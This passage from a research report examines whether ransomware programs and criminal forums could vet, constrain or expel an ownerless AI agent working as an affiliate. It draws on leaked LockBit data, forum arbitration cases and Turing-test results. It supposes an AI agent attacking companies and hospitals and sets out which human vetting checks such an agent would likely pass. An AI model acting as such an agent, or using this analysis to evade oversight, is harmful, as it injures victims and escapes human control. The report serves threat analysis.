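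A state could apply a selective incentive more forcefully. If it tolerated ransomware groups that attacked only foreigners, as critics accuse Russia of doing, it could still threaten to jail any operator whose affiliate caused an international crisis. In the first example, refusal would be worthwhile if each operator would pay more than $30,000 to avoid the threat. But the threat would work only on operators within the state's reach. If one admission is enough to cause the crackdown, a single program abroad that admits the agent could make everyone else's restraint useless.

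### A forum owner with enough to lose

A large enough program might gain by refusing the agent even if no other program does. In the first example, the total harm is $2 million and the agent's business is worth $500,000 in commission. Suppose one program has 40% of the market, six others have 10% each, and each program's share of the harm and the commission matches its size. If the large program refuses the agent, it gives up $200,000 in commission and removes 40% of the harm. Its own share of the harm was $800,000, so it saves 40% of that, or $320,000, and comes out $120,000 ahead.

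Each small program saves $80,000 and pays nothing, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". With these figures, any program with more than a quarter of the market would gain by refusing on its own.

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) uses similar reasoning to explain how governments arise. Roving bandits take what they can and move on, which leaves people little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit, who settles down and collects regular taxes, can take more in the long run by leaving people enough to make work worthwhile and keeping other bandits away. In China in the 1920s, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily but also fought roving bandits, and most people under his rule apparently preferred this to being raided.

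The owner of a large forum could be in much the same position, because a crackdown that interrupts the members' trade also cuts the owner's income. In Olson's model, a ruler who receives a third of any increase in the country's income will spend another dollar on public order if doing so raises that income by at least three dollars. A forum owner with a smaller share of the trade would need a larger return on each dollar spent.

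Some experimental evidence supports leaving punishment to one person. In *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games*, groups with a single punisher cooperated about as much as groups in which everyone could punish, and kept more of their earnings because members did not duplicate each other's punishments. The other members can also share the cost. In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) designed a system in which followers pay into a fund that their leader uses to punish free riders. Forum fees could fund exclusion in the same way.

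The large program would do better to admit the agent if more than 37.5% of the agent's business that it refused went to its rivals, the small programs.

The large program also has to expect to survive for excluding the agent to be worthwhile. Olson notes that a ruler who cares only about getting through the next year gains by seizing property and repudiating debts, and at the extreme behaves like a roving bandit again. If the large program put its chance of still being in business when the crackdown came below 62.5%, it too would do better to take the agent's money now. Its size may make it less likely to last, because police have more to gain from taking down a large program than a small one.

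It may also be getting harder for one owner to keep order in the trade. RUSI reports that many cybercrime groups have fragmented in the past couple of years. But the number of brands probably overstates the difficulty, since some are closed groups that would never admit a stranger. The difficulty depends on how many programs would take the agent, and on how much of its business the largest of them could turn away without the rest taking it.

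Even a program large enough to act alone might prefer to keep the agent. If it could check each victim before supplying the ransomware, it might avoid most of the harm without giving up the $200,000.

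## How forums and ransomware programs admit and control members

A ransomware program can check its affiliates' victims only if it knows who the victims are. In early 2025, LockBit's operator apparently trusted affiliates to identify them accurately. An affiliate entered the victim's website and estimated revenue into a web panel, which produced a copy of the ransomware for that victim. Outsiders know this because someone hacked the panel in May 2025 and published its database.

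Leaks of this kind are good evidence of what members did, rather than what the rules required, but they exist only for groups that someone hacked or betrayed. Researchers also collect forum posts in bulk and apply to join criminal groups under false names. Reports of this undercover work probably make vetting look weaker than it is, because a researcher who fails the interview has little to publish.

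### What forums ask of newcomers

Campobasso and colleagues compared 23 forums on 28 features that could help strangers trust each other, such as paid registration, checks on sellers, guarantors and bans for scammers. To see which features mattered, they searched the forums for 836 aliases of indicted cybercriminals. They classed nine forums as successful, meaning that at least one of these people had used the forum to sell the kind of goods or services that led to their arrest.

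| Feature | Successful forums | Other forums |
|---|---|---|
| Sections that members need approval to enter | 50% | 21% |
| Fee to register | 33% | 7% |
| Checks on sellers | 33% | 17% |
| Working arbitration | 78% | 57% |

Successful forums more often had neutral administrators, who did not sell on the forum themselves, to judge disputes. No other single feature had a statistically significant effect. Arrests are an odd measure of success, though, because a forum whose sellers never get caught counts as a failure.

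The researchers also had to get into the forums. One forum asked what they knew about penetration testing (breaking into networks to test their security) and why they wanted to join. They gave generic answers and got in. Two others admitted them for a fee of no more than $100.

*Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) examines 491 discussion threads from 2020 to 2025 on exploit.in, a large Russian-language forum that charges $200 to register. The threads concern crypters, tools that disguise malware from antivirus software. Members expect each other to trade through a guarantor, who holds the payment and settles disputes. Moderators close the threads of sellers who ignore this, and reopen them only after the seller pays a deposit. The deposits in the study mostly ran from $500 to $1,500, although another passage gives $1,000 to $1,800.

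Newcomers without a reputation offer discounts, or free work in return for a review from an established member. These are much like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. But experienced members thought most crypter sellers were scammers or did poor work. The study covers one product on one forum, and its data include what sellers advertised but not what they delivered.

Nearly all of these controls protect members from being cheated by each other. A guarantor makes sure that the buyer gets working access and the broker gets paid. If the buyer is an AI agent that then uses the access to lock a hospital's computers, neither side has a complaint for the arbitrator, because the sale went as agreed. The members who suffer in the crackdown had no part in the sale. The agent could collect good reviews from its deals until the attack.

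### Interviews, trivia and deposits

Ransomware programs have more reason to care about their affiliates' conduct because the programs' names go on the ransom notes. Some have tried to vet applicants thoroughly. In June 2020, a researcher at the news site CyberNews answered an advertisement that seemed to come from REvil, then one of the best-known programs. Security Affairs republished the researcher's account. The recruiters had put $1 million in bitcoin into their forum wallet to show that they were serious. They wanted native Russian speakers, and planned to catch impostors by asking about Russian and Ukrainian history and street knowledge that "cannot be googled".

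The researcher posed as an experienced Russian criminal and ended up in a text chat with two members of a team that worked with REvil and a second program, Ragnar Locker. They praised the researcher's invented portfolio, asked about Cobalt Strike, a tool that attackers use to control breached networks, and explained how to turn ransoms into cash. Their questions did not keep the researcher out, but the account doesn't include what trivia they asked, if any, so it gives little evidence of how well trivia questions work.

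Interviews can also expose the interviewer. According to SC Media's *Prolific ransomware crook spills the beans on several operations*, researchers from the security company Group-IB posed as would-be affiliates and got a "job interview" with the manager of the Nokoyawa program. The manager described how the program split its ransoms and which victim it was about to negotiate with. Group-IB used such details to trace the manager's career back to 2019.

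Both interviews took place before Operation Endgame, the police campaign that began in May 2024. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0*, published in October 2025, examined what changed afterwards. Programs used much the same vetting process as before, but many owners had become choosier about whom they accepted. Their conditions included:

- a deposit on a reputable forum, for example $5,000
- regular attacks, with programs typically removing affiliates after a month of inactivity, or after 14 days at PlayBoy and 10 at Mamona
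- a minimum ransom demand, often $50,000 or more
- no repeat attacks on the same victim.

Owners also preferred Russian speakers, because they thought English speakers were more likely to be researchers or Western police.

In the earlier calculation, the deposit was $5,000, but deterring the agent took at least $310,000. Such small deposits seem to be meant instead to put off time-wasters and make infiltration more expensive. Flare's *Ransomware-as-a-Service* describes a program that supplies its software only to applicants who bring data from a target they have already prepared or pay $1,500, "to filter out researchers and law enforcement". An applicant with $1,500 can therefore get the software without providing any data.

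Some criminals think money has replaced better checks. In August 2025 a member of the CHAOS ransomware group complained on RAMP, a forum popular with ransomware programs, that such forums had once demanded a perfect reputation and references from other members. The member wrote that reputation now depended only on deposits.

The stricter programs also have many competitors. Recorded Future counted at least 21 new programs that had advertised openly for affiliates since May 2024, while established groups advertised less.

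Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell intelligence about criminals and rely partly on their own monitoring, which outsiders cannot check. These companies don't always agree. Recorded Future lists Anubis among the programs that forbid attacks on healthcare. But Sophos' *Ransomware Groups Evolve Affiliate Models* notes that Anubis's advertisement bars attacks on schools, governments and non-profits without mentioning healthcare, and suggests that its operators may want healthcare victims. The rules may have changed between the two reports.

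### Joining LockBit for $777

LockBit, by contrast, opened a new panel to affiliates in December 2024, ten months after police seized its servers, and advertised that they could start within five minutes. The entry fee was $777. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, analyses the database that leaked from this panel. The database held 75 user accounts, 73 of them for affiliates. Half of the affiliates had an account within 36 minutes of getting an invitation, and the typical active affiliate made a first copy of the ransomware about seven hours later. Gray and colleagues concluded that LockBit had stopped vetting affiliates.

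Even the fee may have been optional. The database lists 72 affiliates as having paid, 43 in bitcoin and 29 in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides its transactions. Bitcoin payments are public, but only 10 of the 43 bitcoin addresses had received any money. LockBit might have waived or postponed the other fees, or collected them some other way. The security company Forescout, which studied the same leak, found that LockBit still asked new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit in its rules, although the payments Forescout could trace were all close to $777.

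Easy entry brought in few good earners. Of the 73 affiliates, 54 created at least one copy of the ransomware and only 10 received a ransom. A single payment of about $2.1 million made up 86% of the total. Gray and colleagues calculate that 11.5% of infected victims paid, compared with 54% under the previous version, LockBit 3.0. The comparison is shaky because the older figure rests on 148 attacks, while LockBit 3.0's leak site listed 1,876 victims. The police operation had also damaged LockBit's reputation, which gave skilled affiliates another reason to stay away.

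The program kept its entry deposit low anyway. When it released its next version in September 2025, it asked newcomers for roughly $500, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025*.

The leaked data appear to be genuine. Gray and colleagues matched 18 commission payments in the database to ransoms on the public bitcoin ledger, and the panel's structure fits screenshots that Britain's National Crime Agency had published. But 35 records of victims' machines and one user account are missing. The gaps come in clusters, so somebody may have deleted records on purpose. LockBit's administrator also dismissed the system as a "lite" panel. If so, experienced affiliates may have used another panel with stricter entry.

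### Control after entry

LockBit let its affiliates negotiate with victims and collect the ransom themselves, but kept the means of unlocking the files. A payment worked as follows:

1. The victim sends the ransom to the affiliate's bitcoin address.
2. The affiliate sends 20% to an address that the operator controls.
3. The operator joins the chat and hands over the decryptor, the program that restores the files.

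Affiliates had to ask the operator before unlocking even a few files as a demonstration. In the chats, some told impatient victims that they had to wait for "the boss".

This arrangement makes it hard for an affiliate to keep the operator's share, and it would constrain an AI agent as much as a person. But it does little to enforce a red line, because the operator steps in only after the attack, when a hospital has already lost the use of its computers. The operator can then deny the affiliate any profit, or give the hospital a free decryptor, which may shorten the disruption.

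The operator's keys also matter less when a victim pays only to stop the publication of stolen data, because the affiliate then doesn't need a decryptor. Forescout found two negotiations that seemed to have moved away from LockBit's chat system, possibly to avoid the commission. One program, Hunters International, announced in August 2024 that it would steal data without locking files.

LockBit's administrators could also pause an account, and they labelled users "newbie", "pentester", "verified", "scammer" or "target ru". Only five users were "verified". The labels suggest that LockBit, which barely checked affiliates before they joined, judged them by their conduct afterwards. It could label an ownerless agent in the same way.

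Enforcement was patchy, however. One affiliate took $6,000 from a Chinese manufacturer and supplied a decryptor that failed on many of the company's files. The affiliate then stopped answering most of the victim's messages, which broke LockBit's terms of service. The affiliate's account stayed open, and the affiliate reported another victim a few weeks later.

Operators who choose the targets themselves have much firmer control. Nokoyawa's manager gave affiliates access to networks that a botnet (a collection of hijacked computers) had already breached, and in return they accepted a smaller share of the ransom, 65%. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at the core of The Gentlemen, one of the busiest programs of 2026. Its administrator, known as zeta88, picks companies and assigns them to teams of two or three. Such an operator can leave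 hospitals off the list without knowing whether a person or an AI agent will carry out the attack. This works only if members attack no other targets, but members who depend on the operator for access have less opportunity to attack others.

The Gentlemen's controls seem to vary with trust. Newcomers used a chat server that core members were leaving, and Check Point Research's *DFIR Report The Gentlemen* notes that only verified partners get the group's tools for disabling security software. But KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) shows that affiliates run their own negotiations, receive ransoms in their own wallets and pass 10% to zeta88. An AI agent working as an affiliate would have a lot of freedom.

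Check Point Research and KELA both worked from leaked internal chats, but they identify the user hastalamuerte differently. Check Point Research thinks hastalamuerte and zeta88 are very likely the same person, while KELA describes hastalamuerte as an access broker who works with the group. If Check Point Research is right, the head of The Gentlemen had been an affiliate of the rival program Qilin only months earlier, and had filed a complaint on RAMP over $48,000 in unpaid earnings.

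The two companies had only about 44 megabytes of what the seller claimed was 16 gigabytes of data, but they still had months of private conversation to compare. Administrators checking whether a new applicant was an agent they had already expelled would usually have much less to compare.

### When affiliates attacked Russian targets

Like many programs, LockBit forbids attacks on Russia and other post-Soviet states. The leak is the best available record of how a program enforces such a ban, because it shows two affiliates breaking it.

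One LockBit affiliate locked the files of a Russian state-owned construction company. The victim said at once that it was part of the Russian administration. The affiliate replied that there were "new rules" and demanded $50,000. A LockBit administrator then took over the chat, switched to Russian and offered a free decryptor, which did not work. The administrator said somebody had hacked the affiliate's account, and speculated about an FBI operation or a trap set by competitors. Later the administrator accused the affiliate of deliberately damaging the files to hurt LockBit's reputation. LockBit suspended the account and labeled it "target ru".

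The other affiliate attacked a Russian municipality. When the municipality explained who it was, the affiliate promised to unlock its files for free, but that decryptor failed too. The last messages mention plans to contact the federal authorities. LockBit suspended this affiliate's account as well.

LockBit therefore quickly excluded affiliates who endangered it, but only after both victims had lost their files, and it couldn't undo the damage. The administrator also doesn't seem to have known who was behind the first attack. The administrator could read the account's chats, and its entry fee was one of the few that Forescout could trace on the bitcoin ledger, yet the administrator still wavered between suspecting a hacker, the FBI, competitors and the affiliate. LockBit could suspend the account without knowing who was responsible, and could have suspended an ownerless agent's account in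 the same way.

Software could have caught these attacks earlier. Four entries in the database involve web addresses ending in .ru, though one was a test site and another was a copy of the ransomware made for a Russian bank, with no sign of an attack. The panel evidently did not reject such addresses automatically. Europol reported that a later version of LockBit checks whether a machine is in Russia before it runs. That check works the same way whether the user is a careless person or an AI agent. It works well for enforcing national borders because a computer's settings show its language and often its location, but they rarely show that it belongs to a hospital or to a supplier that a hospital depends on.

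LockBit swiftly punished violations of the rule that protected it from the Russian state, but it was far more relaxed about victims elsewhere. One of its five "verified" affiliates attacked local governments in Austria and the Czech Republic, and the Austrian one paid $21,000. That affiliate's account was still active at the time of the leak.

Recorded Future argues that since 2023 Russia has moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized servers and money from Cryptex and two related money-laundering services. About a week later, Russian investigators announced they had arrested nearly 100 people connected with two of the three services and seized $16 million. But Recorded Future saw no Russian action against Vitalii Kovalev, whom German police named as a leader of the Trickbot and Conti groups. In leaked chats, another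 criminal linked the leader of Trickbot to the FSB, Russia's security service.

Recorded Future concludes that Russia protects criminals who are useful to its intelligence services and sacrifices those who only handle money. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because both arrests and the lack of them are taken as signs of the same policy. Recorded Future treats these events as indicators, not proof.

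If it is right, operators in Russia have good reason to drop any affiliate that embarrasses the government, including an AI agent. They have less reason to act when the damage is in a country whose police cannot reach them. An attack on a foreign hospital would give them as strong a reason only if it caused enough diplomatic trouble for Moscow to withdraw its protection, as it may have done with Cryptex.

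### Would an AI agent fail these checks?

No source describes an AI agent applying to a forum or ransomware program, so the answers below are inferences from what each check measures.

| Check | What it mainly tests | Would an AI agent fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee or deposit | Money | Only if it had no funds |
| Questions about tools and past work | Skill | Probably not, if it could carry out attacks |
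| Data from a prepared target | Skill, and willingness to commit a crime | Probably not, if it could carry out attacks |
| Questions about Russian life | Culture | Unknown |
| References and a long record | History | Yes at first, perhaps not later |
| Regular attacks | Commitment | Probably not |
| CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors | Being human | Unknown |

Tests of skill can exclude agents that are too weak to break into anything, but more dangerous agents, such as one able to lock a hospital group's computers, should do better on them. Requiring proof of a past crime helps exclude police officers and researchers, because the law or their employers forbid them to provide it, but those rules wouldn't restrain an agent that already attacks companies.

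The recruiters in 2020 designed their trivia test to catch foreigners who could use a search engine. A language model has learned from a great deal of Russian text and does not need to look things up, so the test may now be much less effective. It could still work if the questions drew on experiences that people seldom write down, but nobody has published a trial.

Removing inactive members might even favour an agent, which can stay active continuously. The practice also pushes affiliates to attack often. An affiliate with ten days to find a victim or lose its account has less time to check whether a company supplies a hospital.

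References are the hardest check for a newcomer to pass, because they take time and other people's cooperation. A closed group would probably turn away an unknown agent, as it would any stranger, but open programs exist to recruit strangers. A track record also stops being a safeguard once the agent has built one. The agent in the invented case had four paying victims by August, which might well have made it "verified" on LockBit's panel.

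Only two of the 28 features that Campobasso and colleagues examined are meant to tell people from machines, and both are CAPTCHAs. Forums use them mainly to hinder programs that copy their pages. Successful forums used them less often than the others, and the researchers were still able to run their own search programs on 20 of the 23 forums. None of the accounts of vetting mentions a required video call or in-person meeting. An experienced criminal might still notice something odd in conversation, but that depends on how well people can spot an AI.

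Criminals already buy services through automated systems. Some crypter sellers on exploit.in serve customers entirely through an automated Telegram account, with little or no human support and prices from $5 a file. The buyer cares whether the disguised malware gets past antivirus software. Human members also use AI openly. The Gentlemen's administrator built the program's control panel in three days with an AI coding tool, and told affiliates to look up technical questions with a language model before asking in the chat. In a group like that, a message that reads like a model's output would not show that the account was run by an AI agent.

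## Cases of expulsion and what followed

A forum or program that let a dangerous agent in could still expel it later. According to ReliaQuest, forums most often expel people for cheating other members. Few of these cases leave a detailed record. One exception is from January 2024, when two leading forums expelled LockBit's administrator after an argument about money.

### A broker's complaint against LockBit

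In December 2023 an access broker offered LockBit's chief administrator, known online as LockBitSupp, access to several companies. The broker later filed the log of their chat as evidence, and Flare's *LockBit's Conversation on XSS Forum with an Initial Access Broker* (2024) translates it. On 24 December the broker, who had already handed over the first access, asked what percentage to expect. LockBitSupp answered that they should get the payment first and decide afterwards.

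The first company paid after about a month of negotiation. On 28 January LockBitSupp offered to treat the access as a purchase and asked the broker to name a price. For longer cooperation, LockBitSupp proposed a share that would start at 10% of a ransom and rise by one percentage point with each company that paid, up to 20%. The broker, who had wanted 25%, called the terms unfair and complained to the administrators of XSS, a large Russian-language forum.

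Sentsova and DiMaggio describe the arbitration in *This Forum is a Bunch of Communists and They Set Me Up*. The broker wanted $4 million. After both sides submitted chat logs, an administrator told LockBitSupp to hand over 10% of the ransom, but LockBitSupp refused. On 30 January XSS banned the account and labelled it a "ripper", forum slang for a swindler. Exploit, the other leading Russian-language forum, then banned it too. LockBitSupp told Sentsova and DiMaggio that a ban on one forum automatically leads to bans on the others.

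RAMP, the forum devoted to ransomware, did not join XSS and Exploit in banning LockBitSupp. LockBitSupp appealed there on 1 February, and three days later RAMP's administrator ruled that LockBitSupp had done nothing wrong, because the logs contained no agreed price. XSS and Exploit kept their bans despite the ruling.

Sentsova and DiMaggio think RAMP had the better argument. XSS normally expects a complainant to prove an agreement existed, and its administrator accepted that there was none. LockBitSupp blamed a friendship between that administrator and a former moderator, which Sentsova and DiMaggio found plausible but could not confirm. Dissent (2024), in *LockBitSupp banned as a "ripper"*, was less sympathetic and thought LockBitSupp should have paid something reasonable. Most forum members who commented seem to have agreed.

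The broker won against one of the best-known names in the trade, even though the broker's forum account was 18 days old and had no reputation. Neither side had to prove who they were. The ban came about two days after the last messages in the log.

LockBitSupp refused to pay despite the threat of a ban. If the $4 million was the 25% that the broker had asked for, the ransom was $16 million and the ruling would have cost LockBitSupp $1.6 million. LockBitSupp evidently did not think two forum accounts were worth that much, and may also have refused out of pride or to discourage similar claims.

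### What the ban did to LockBit

On 19 February 2024, 20 days after the ban, police from several countries took over LockBit's servers in Operation Cronos. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* reports a clear drop in LockBit infections after the operation, with only one small cluster of new attacks in the next three weeks. LockBit's leak site soon listed 95 more victims, but over two-thirds of them had been attacked before the operation.

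The police operation explains this drop much better than the ban does. The police had seized the servers that affiliates depended on, read their chats and published a list of their accounts. Trend Micro gives no separate figures for the 20 days when LockBit was banned but still had its servers, so nobody can say whether the ban alone reduced its attacks.

The ban made it harder for LockBitSupp to respond to the crisis. LockBitSupp could not reassure affiliates on XSS or Exploit, where other members were discussing the takeover and some were enjoying it. One access broker advertised that they would not work with anyone from LockBit. Trend Micro could not tell whether this broker was worried about the police or about not getting paid. But LockBitSupp could still post on RAMP, and used it to publish a new contact address and look for access to government and university networks.

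The ban also lasted at least 19 months. Check Point Research reports that by early September 2025 LockBitSupp had asked XSS for reinstatement, and that the administrator put the request to a vote and members rejected it. They may have been unusually nervous, because Europol had announced the arrest of an XSS administrator that July, according to Krebs on Security. LockBit released its new version on RAMP instead. Arete's *LockBit 5.0* reports that the group opened a new leak site in December and listed more than 100 alleged victims. Some of these may be earlier victims listed again, but LockBit was clearly still operating.

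LockBitSupp could have opened a new XSS account under another name, and may have done so. But the LockBit name attracts affiliates, and LockBitSupp could not advertise it from a stranger's account. The ban therefore roughly fits Friedman and Resnick's model, because it hurt a member whose old name was worth more than a new one. An AI agent working as an affiliate has no brand to advertise, so it could apply again as a stranger, though it would lose its reviews and contacts.

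### Where the programs went after the 2021 bans

Forums made their clearest collective response to a crackdown in May 2021, after the DarkSide attack on Colonial Pipeline. XSS banned ransomware affiliate programs and the rental and sale of ransomware, and its administrator complained of "too much PR", according to *Russian language hacking forum bans ransomware related ads*. Exploit followed a day later. The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads* also lists RaidForums, but according to ReliaQuest's *How has forum life adapted to the recent ransomware ban*, the RaidForums administrator was joking. XSS and Exploit deleted the old advertisements, but programs soon returned with posts saying their "team" was "looking for pentesters". About a year after the bans, ReliaQuest found almost no compliance and no fall in ransomware attacks. Some programs had planned to recruit privately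 through referrals, as Flashpoint reports of one called Avaddon. Others advertised on RAMP, which was created in July 2021 in response to the bans.

RAMP let programs describe their software and terms openly, which mattered most to new groups without a reputation. LockBit and Conti joined early. But in January 2022 XSS and Exploit banned RAMP's second owner after a public quarrel with LockBit's representative, and many RAMP users became worried about their safety. Activity fell further after Conti closed that May. ReliaQuest thought some programs had probably gone back to XSS and Exploit, where they could still recruit if they worded their posts carefully.

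RAMP recovered and remained a major meeting place until the FBI seized it on 28 January 2026. Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026) traces where RAMP's users went. The Qilin program advertised on T1erOne, a new closed forum that admits people who can prove their activity on other forums or pay $450. Another program, DragonForce, joined an open forum called Rehub on the day of the seizure. LockBit and The Gentlemen had been on Rehub since September 2025. Some XSS members wanted their forum to allow ransomware again, but its administrators kept the ban on recruiting affiliates.

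An expelled agent would have little trouble joining another forum. Rehub requires only a username, a password and the answer to a simple security question. T1erOne would be harder to enter with a bad record if its administrators check whether other forums have labeled an applicant a "ripper", or cheat, but the agent could use a new name and pay the $450 fee. It would have more trouble rebuilding trust. Allodi and colleagues argue that criminals choose forums partly for the protection they offer against cheats, so a forum that anyone can join may have fewer partners worth dealing with.

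### The exposure of Lumma's alleged staff

Criminals can also punish each other without an administrator, by publishing the real identity of someone who works under a pseudonym. In 2025 somebody did this to people who allegedly ran Lumma, a service that rents out software for stealing passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency from infected computers. Lumma had already survived a police operation that May that took away more than 2,300 of its internet domains, according to Bitdefender's *LummaStealer Is Getting a Second Life Alongside CastleLoader*.

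The exposure began in late August and continued into October. Trend Micro's *Shifts in the Underground* describes a website called "Lumma Rats", which published the passport numbers, bank details, passwords and social media profiles of five people. The publishers added threats and accused Lumma's team of putting profit ahead of its customers' security. There was no arbitration, and nobody gave the five a chance to answer. Trend Micro thinks the publishers had inside knowledge or access to hacked accounts, and reports allegations that competitors were behind the campaign. It warns that nobody has independently verified that the five worked for Lumma.

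From early September, Trend Micro saw fewer new copies of the malware and fewer new servers controlling it. On 17 September, someone reportedly took over the Telegram accounts Lumma used to reach its customers. Many customers said they were moving to two rival services, Vidar and StealC. Losing the accounts probably worsened the decline but cannot fully explain it, because the decline had already started. The exposure fits the timing better, though Trend Micro could not tell whether Lumma had lost important staff, lost its customers' trust or become afraid to continue.

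The decline was brief. Trend Micro's *Increase in Lumma Stealer Activity Coincides with Use of Adaptive Browser Fingerprinting* reports that activity rose from the week of 20 October. Lumma's operators still kept a low profile on forums, and some new copies of the malware tried to contact servers that Microsoft had seized, which suggests careless management. By February 2026, Bitdefender considered Lumma "back at scale".

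Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) also calls Lumma resilient. Lumma accounted for more than 35% of the control servers the company detected for password-stealing malware in 2025, more than any rival. But that figure covers the whole year, including eight months before the exposure, so it is weak evidence of how much business Lumma regained.

Some of Lumma's developers may also have started again under another name. *Remus* (Krejsa and Rubín, 2026) compares Lumma with a newer password stealer called Remus. Both got around the Chrome browser's encryption in a way the two researchers had never seen in other malware. Test versions closely related to Remus, dated 16 September 2025, in the middle of the exposure, also contained a link to a Steam gaming profile that several copies of Lumma had used. Krejsa and Rubín suggest that some of Lumma's developers left, or that the team rebranded.

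Flashpoint's *Remus Stealer* found Remus on sale from March 2026 for $250 to $1,000, depending on the subscription. Its developer denies that it is a rebrand of Lumma, and Flashpoint acknowledges that the similarities to Lumma's code might be imitation. Either way, buyers mostly do not hold Lumma's troubles against Remus.

### Why exposure needs a person with a name

Exposing a criminal's identity does more lasting damage than a ban because the consequences follow the person from one account to the next. Police can arrest them, rivals can blackmail them, and partners may fear that they will cooperate with the police in return for a lighter sentence. If the five people named on "Lumma Rats" really worked for Lumma, they could write new malware under a new brand and still face these risks.

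Publicly identifying a criminal does not always stop them. Krebs on Security reported that in May 2024 Western governments identified the person they believed to be LockBit's leader, known as LockBitSupp. But police never caught LockBitSupp, who was asking to rejoin XSS 16 months later. Exposure probably works best against people who live within reach of the police, or of other criminals who want to hurt them.

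Exposing an agent's hidden human controller might work as well as exposure did against Lumma. But an agent without an owner has no real name to publish, and the people investigating it might name a former controller, someone the agent had hired, or a stranger whose identity it had stolen. That person could go to prison or suffer violence while the agent kept operating. Lumma's customers began leaving before anyone had verified the five names, so a mistaken accusation might do as much damage as a correct one.

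Lumma also lost accounts and customers, which did not depend on anyone being named. An AI agent running a similar service could lose them too. An agent working as an affiliate has fewer customers to lose, because its income comes from victims, who do not choose their attacker.

### Cheating a member or endangering everyone

| Case | Offence | Who acted? | Penalty | Could the offender return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
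| LockBit, 2024 | Refusing to pay an access broker | Administrators of XSS and Exploit | Ban and "ripper" label | Not to XSS under its own name, but it used other forums |
| Ransomware programs, 2021 | Attracting police attention | Administrators of XSS and Exploit | Deleted advertisements and some bans | Yes, if they avoided the word "ransomware" |
| Lumma, 2025 | Allegedly putting customers at risk for profit | Unknown people, allegedly competitors | Exposure | The service recovered, but the people named cannot undo it |

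Of these cases, the 2021 bans are the most relevant to an agent that provokes a crackdown, because the administrators were trying to protect the forums themselves. But they mostly changed the rules for everyone instead of singling out whoever had caused the trouble. Even the formal case against DarkSide, whose affiliate had attacked the pipeline, was about debt. One forum banned DarkSide after a self-described affiliate claimed it was owed money, as the news site DataBreaches reported in *Secret Chats Show How Cybergang Became a Ransomware Powerhouse* (2021). The arbitrator could not approve the claim because the affiliate had no logs and could not name the victim.

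XSS was also holding 22 bitcoin that DarkSide had deposited to show that it was trustworthy. DarkSide told affiliates that this deposit would compensate them, according to *A second Russian language hacking forum bans ransomware related ads*. Security Affairs' *Bitcoins of DarkSide ransomware gang still locked in hacker forum's escrow* describes claims from affiliates who wanted their share of ransoms, not from members who had lost business in the crackdown.

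LockBit's case was similar. LockBitSupp joined XSS in March 2021 and, according to Sentsova and DiMaggio, often discussed ransomware there without punishment, even after the forum banned the topic that May. When XSS expelled LockBitSupp in January 2024, an administrator cited the rule against ransomware, but only after a broker had complained about money.

An attack that endangers everyone may leave no member with a complaint to file, so administrators have to act on their own initiative, as they sometimes do. Forums banned the representative of the REvil program after REvil's 2021 attack on Kaseya, a software company whose products reached many other businesses. ReliaQuest reports that the ban followed the attack but doesn't give the formal charge, so the forums might have had another reason.

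Qilin's operators also intervened after one of their affiliates attacked Shamir Medical Center, an Israeli hospital, which Qilin briefly listed on its leak site. Erez Dassa, an Israeli researcher who thought the affiliate was probably linked to Iran, contacted the operators. By his account, they agreed that an association with terrorism or politics could bring more pressure on the group, and they removed the listing. Check Point Research's account of the episode mentions no penalty for the affiliate and notes that Qilin still lists other healthcare victims. The operators seem to have objected more to the politics of the attack than to the choice of a hospital.

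Administrators could find a pretext to expel an AI agent even if it had cheated nobody, since forum rules are vague and members can rarely challenge a decision. But they might hesitate for fear of retaliation. After the 2021 bans, someone repeatedly flooded Exploit with junk traffic to knock it offline, and ReliaQuest reports suspicions that banned members were responsible. An agent able to break into companies could probably do the same.

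### The expulsions nobody hears about

These cases are not a fair sample, because most expulsions from ransomware programs probably happen quietly. Sentsova and DiMaggio note that public complaints against notorious criminals are rare, since members frown on airing private disputes. After Operation Cronos, for example, LockBitSupp searched for infiltrators and removed every affiliate who had not brought in a ransom. Trend Micro learned of this because LockBitSupp mentioned it while answering another broker's complaint on RAMP.

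Forums may have expelled AI agents without realising it. Members already report accounts they take for bots, and ReliaQuest describes an English-language forum that banned one suspected of copying its pages. Members there had noticed that the account had no posts and no reputation. An agent that had traded successfully for months would not stand out for those reasons.

Failed expulsions are even harder to find, because a banned member who returns successfully looks like any other newcomer. Krejsa and Rubín could connect Remus to Lumma because they had the code of both, which most forum administrators would not have. Nobody can calculate how often expulsion works without knowing how many people come back unnoticed. The known cases also mostly involve famous brands, which lose the most when they give up their names. An AI agent with an ordinary affiliate's account would have much less to lose,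 and its return would be harder to notice.

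## Whether people can tell an AI agent from a person

An administrator who wants to keep out ownerless agents has to judge whether an AI runs an account and whether a human controls that AI. Chat messages might reveal that an AI is writing them, but they reveal much less about a human controller, who may not have written any of them. Nearly all the research is about recognising an AI, and people do badly even at that.

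### Conversation tests

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, ran the best-known recent version, which they released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that the 284 participants were students and people recruited online, and that each judge chatted with the person and the machine at once, on a split screen, for five minutes.

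| AI | Instructed to play a character? | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human more than half the time. Random guessing would have given 50%, so it seemed more human than the actual humans. Judges mostly made small talk, and they took typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person.

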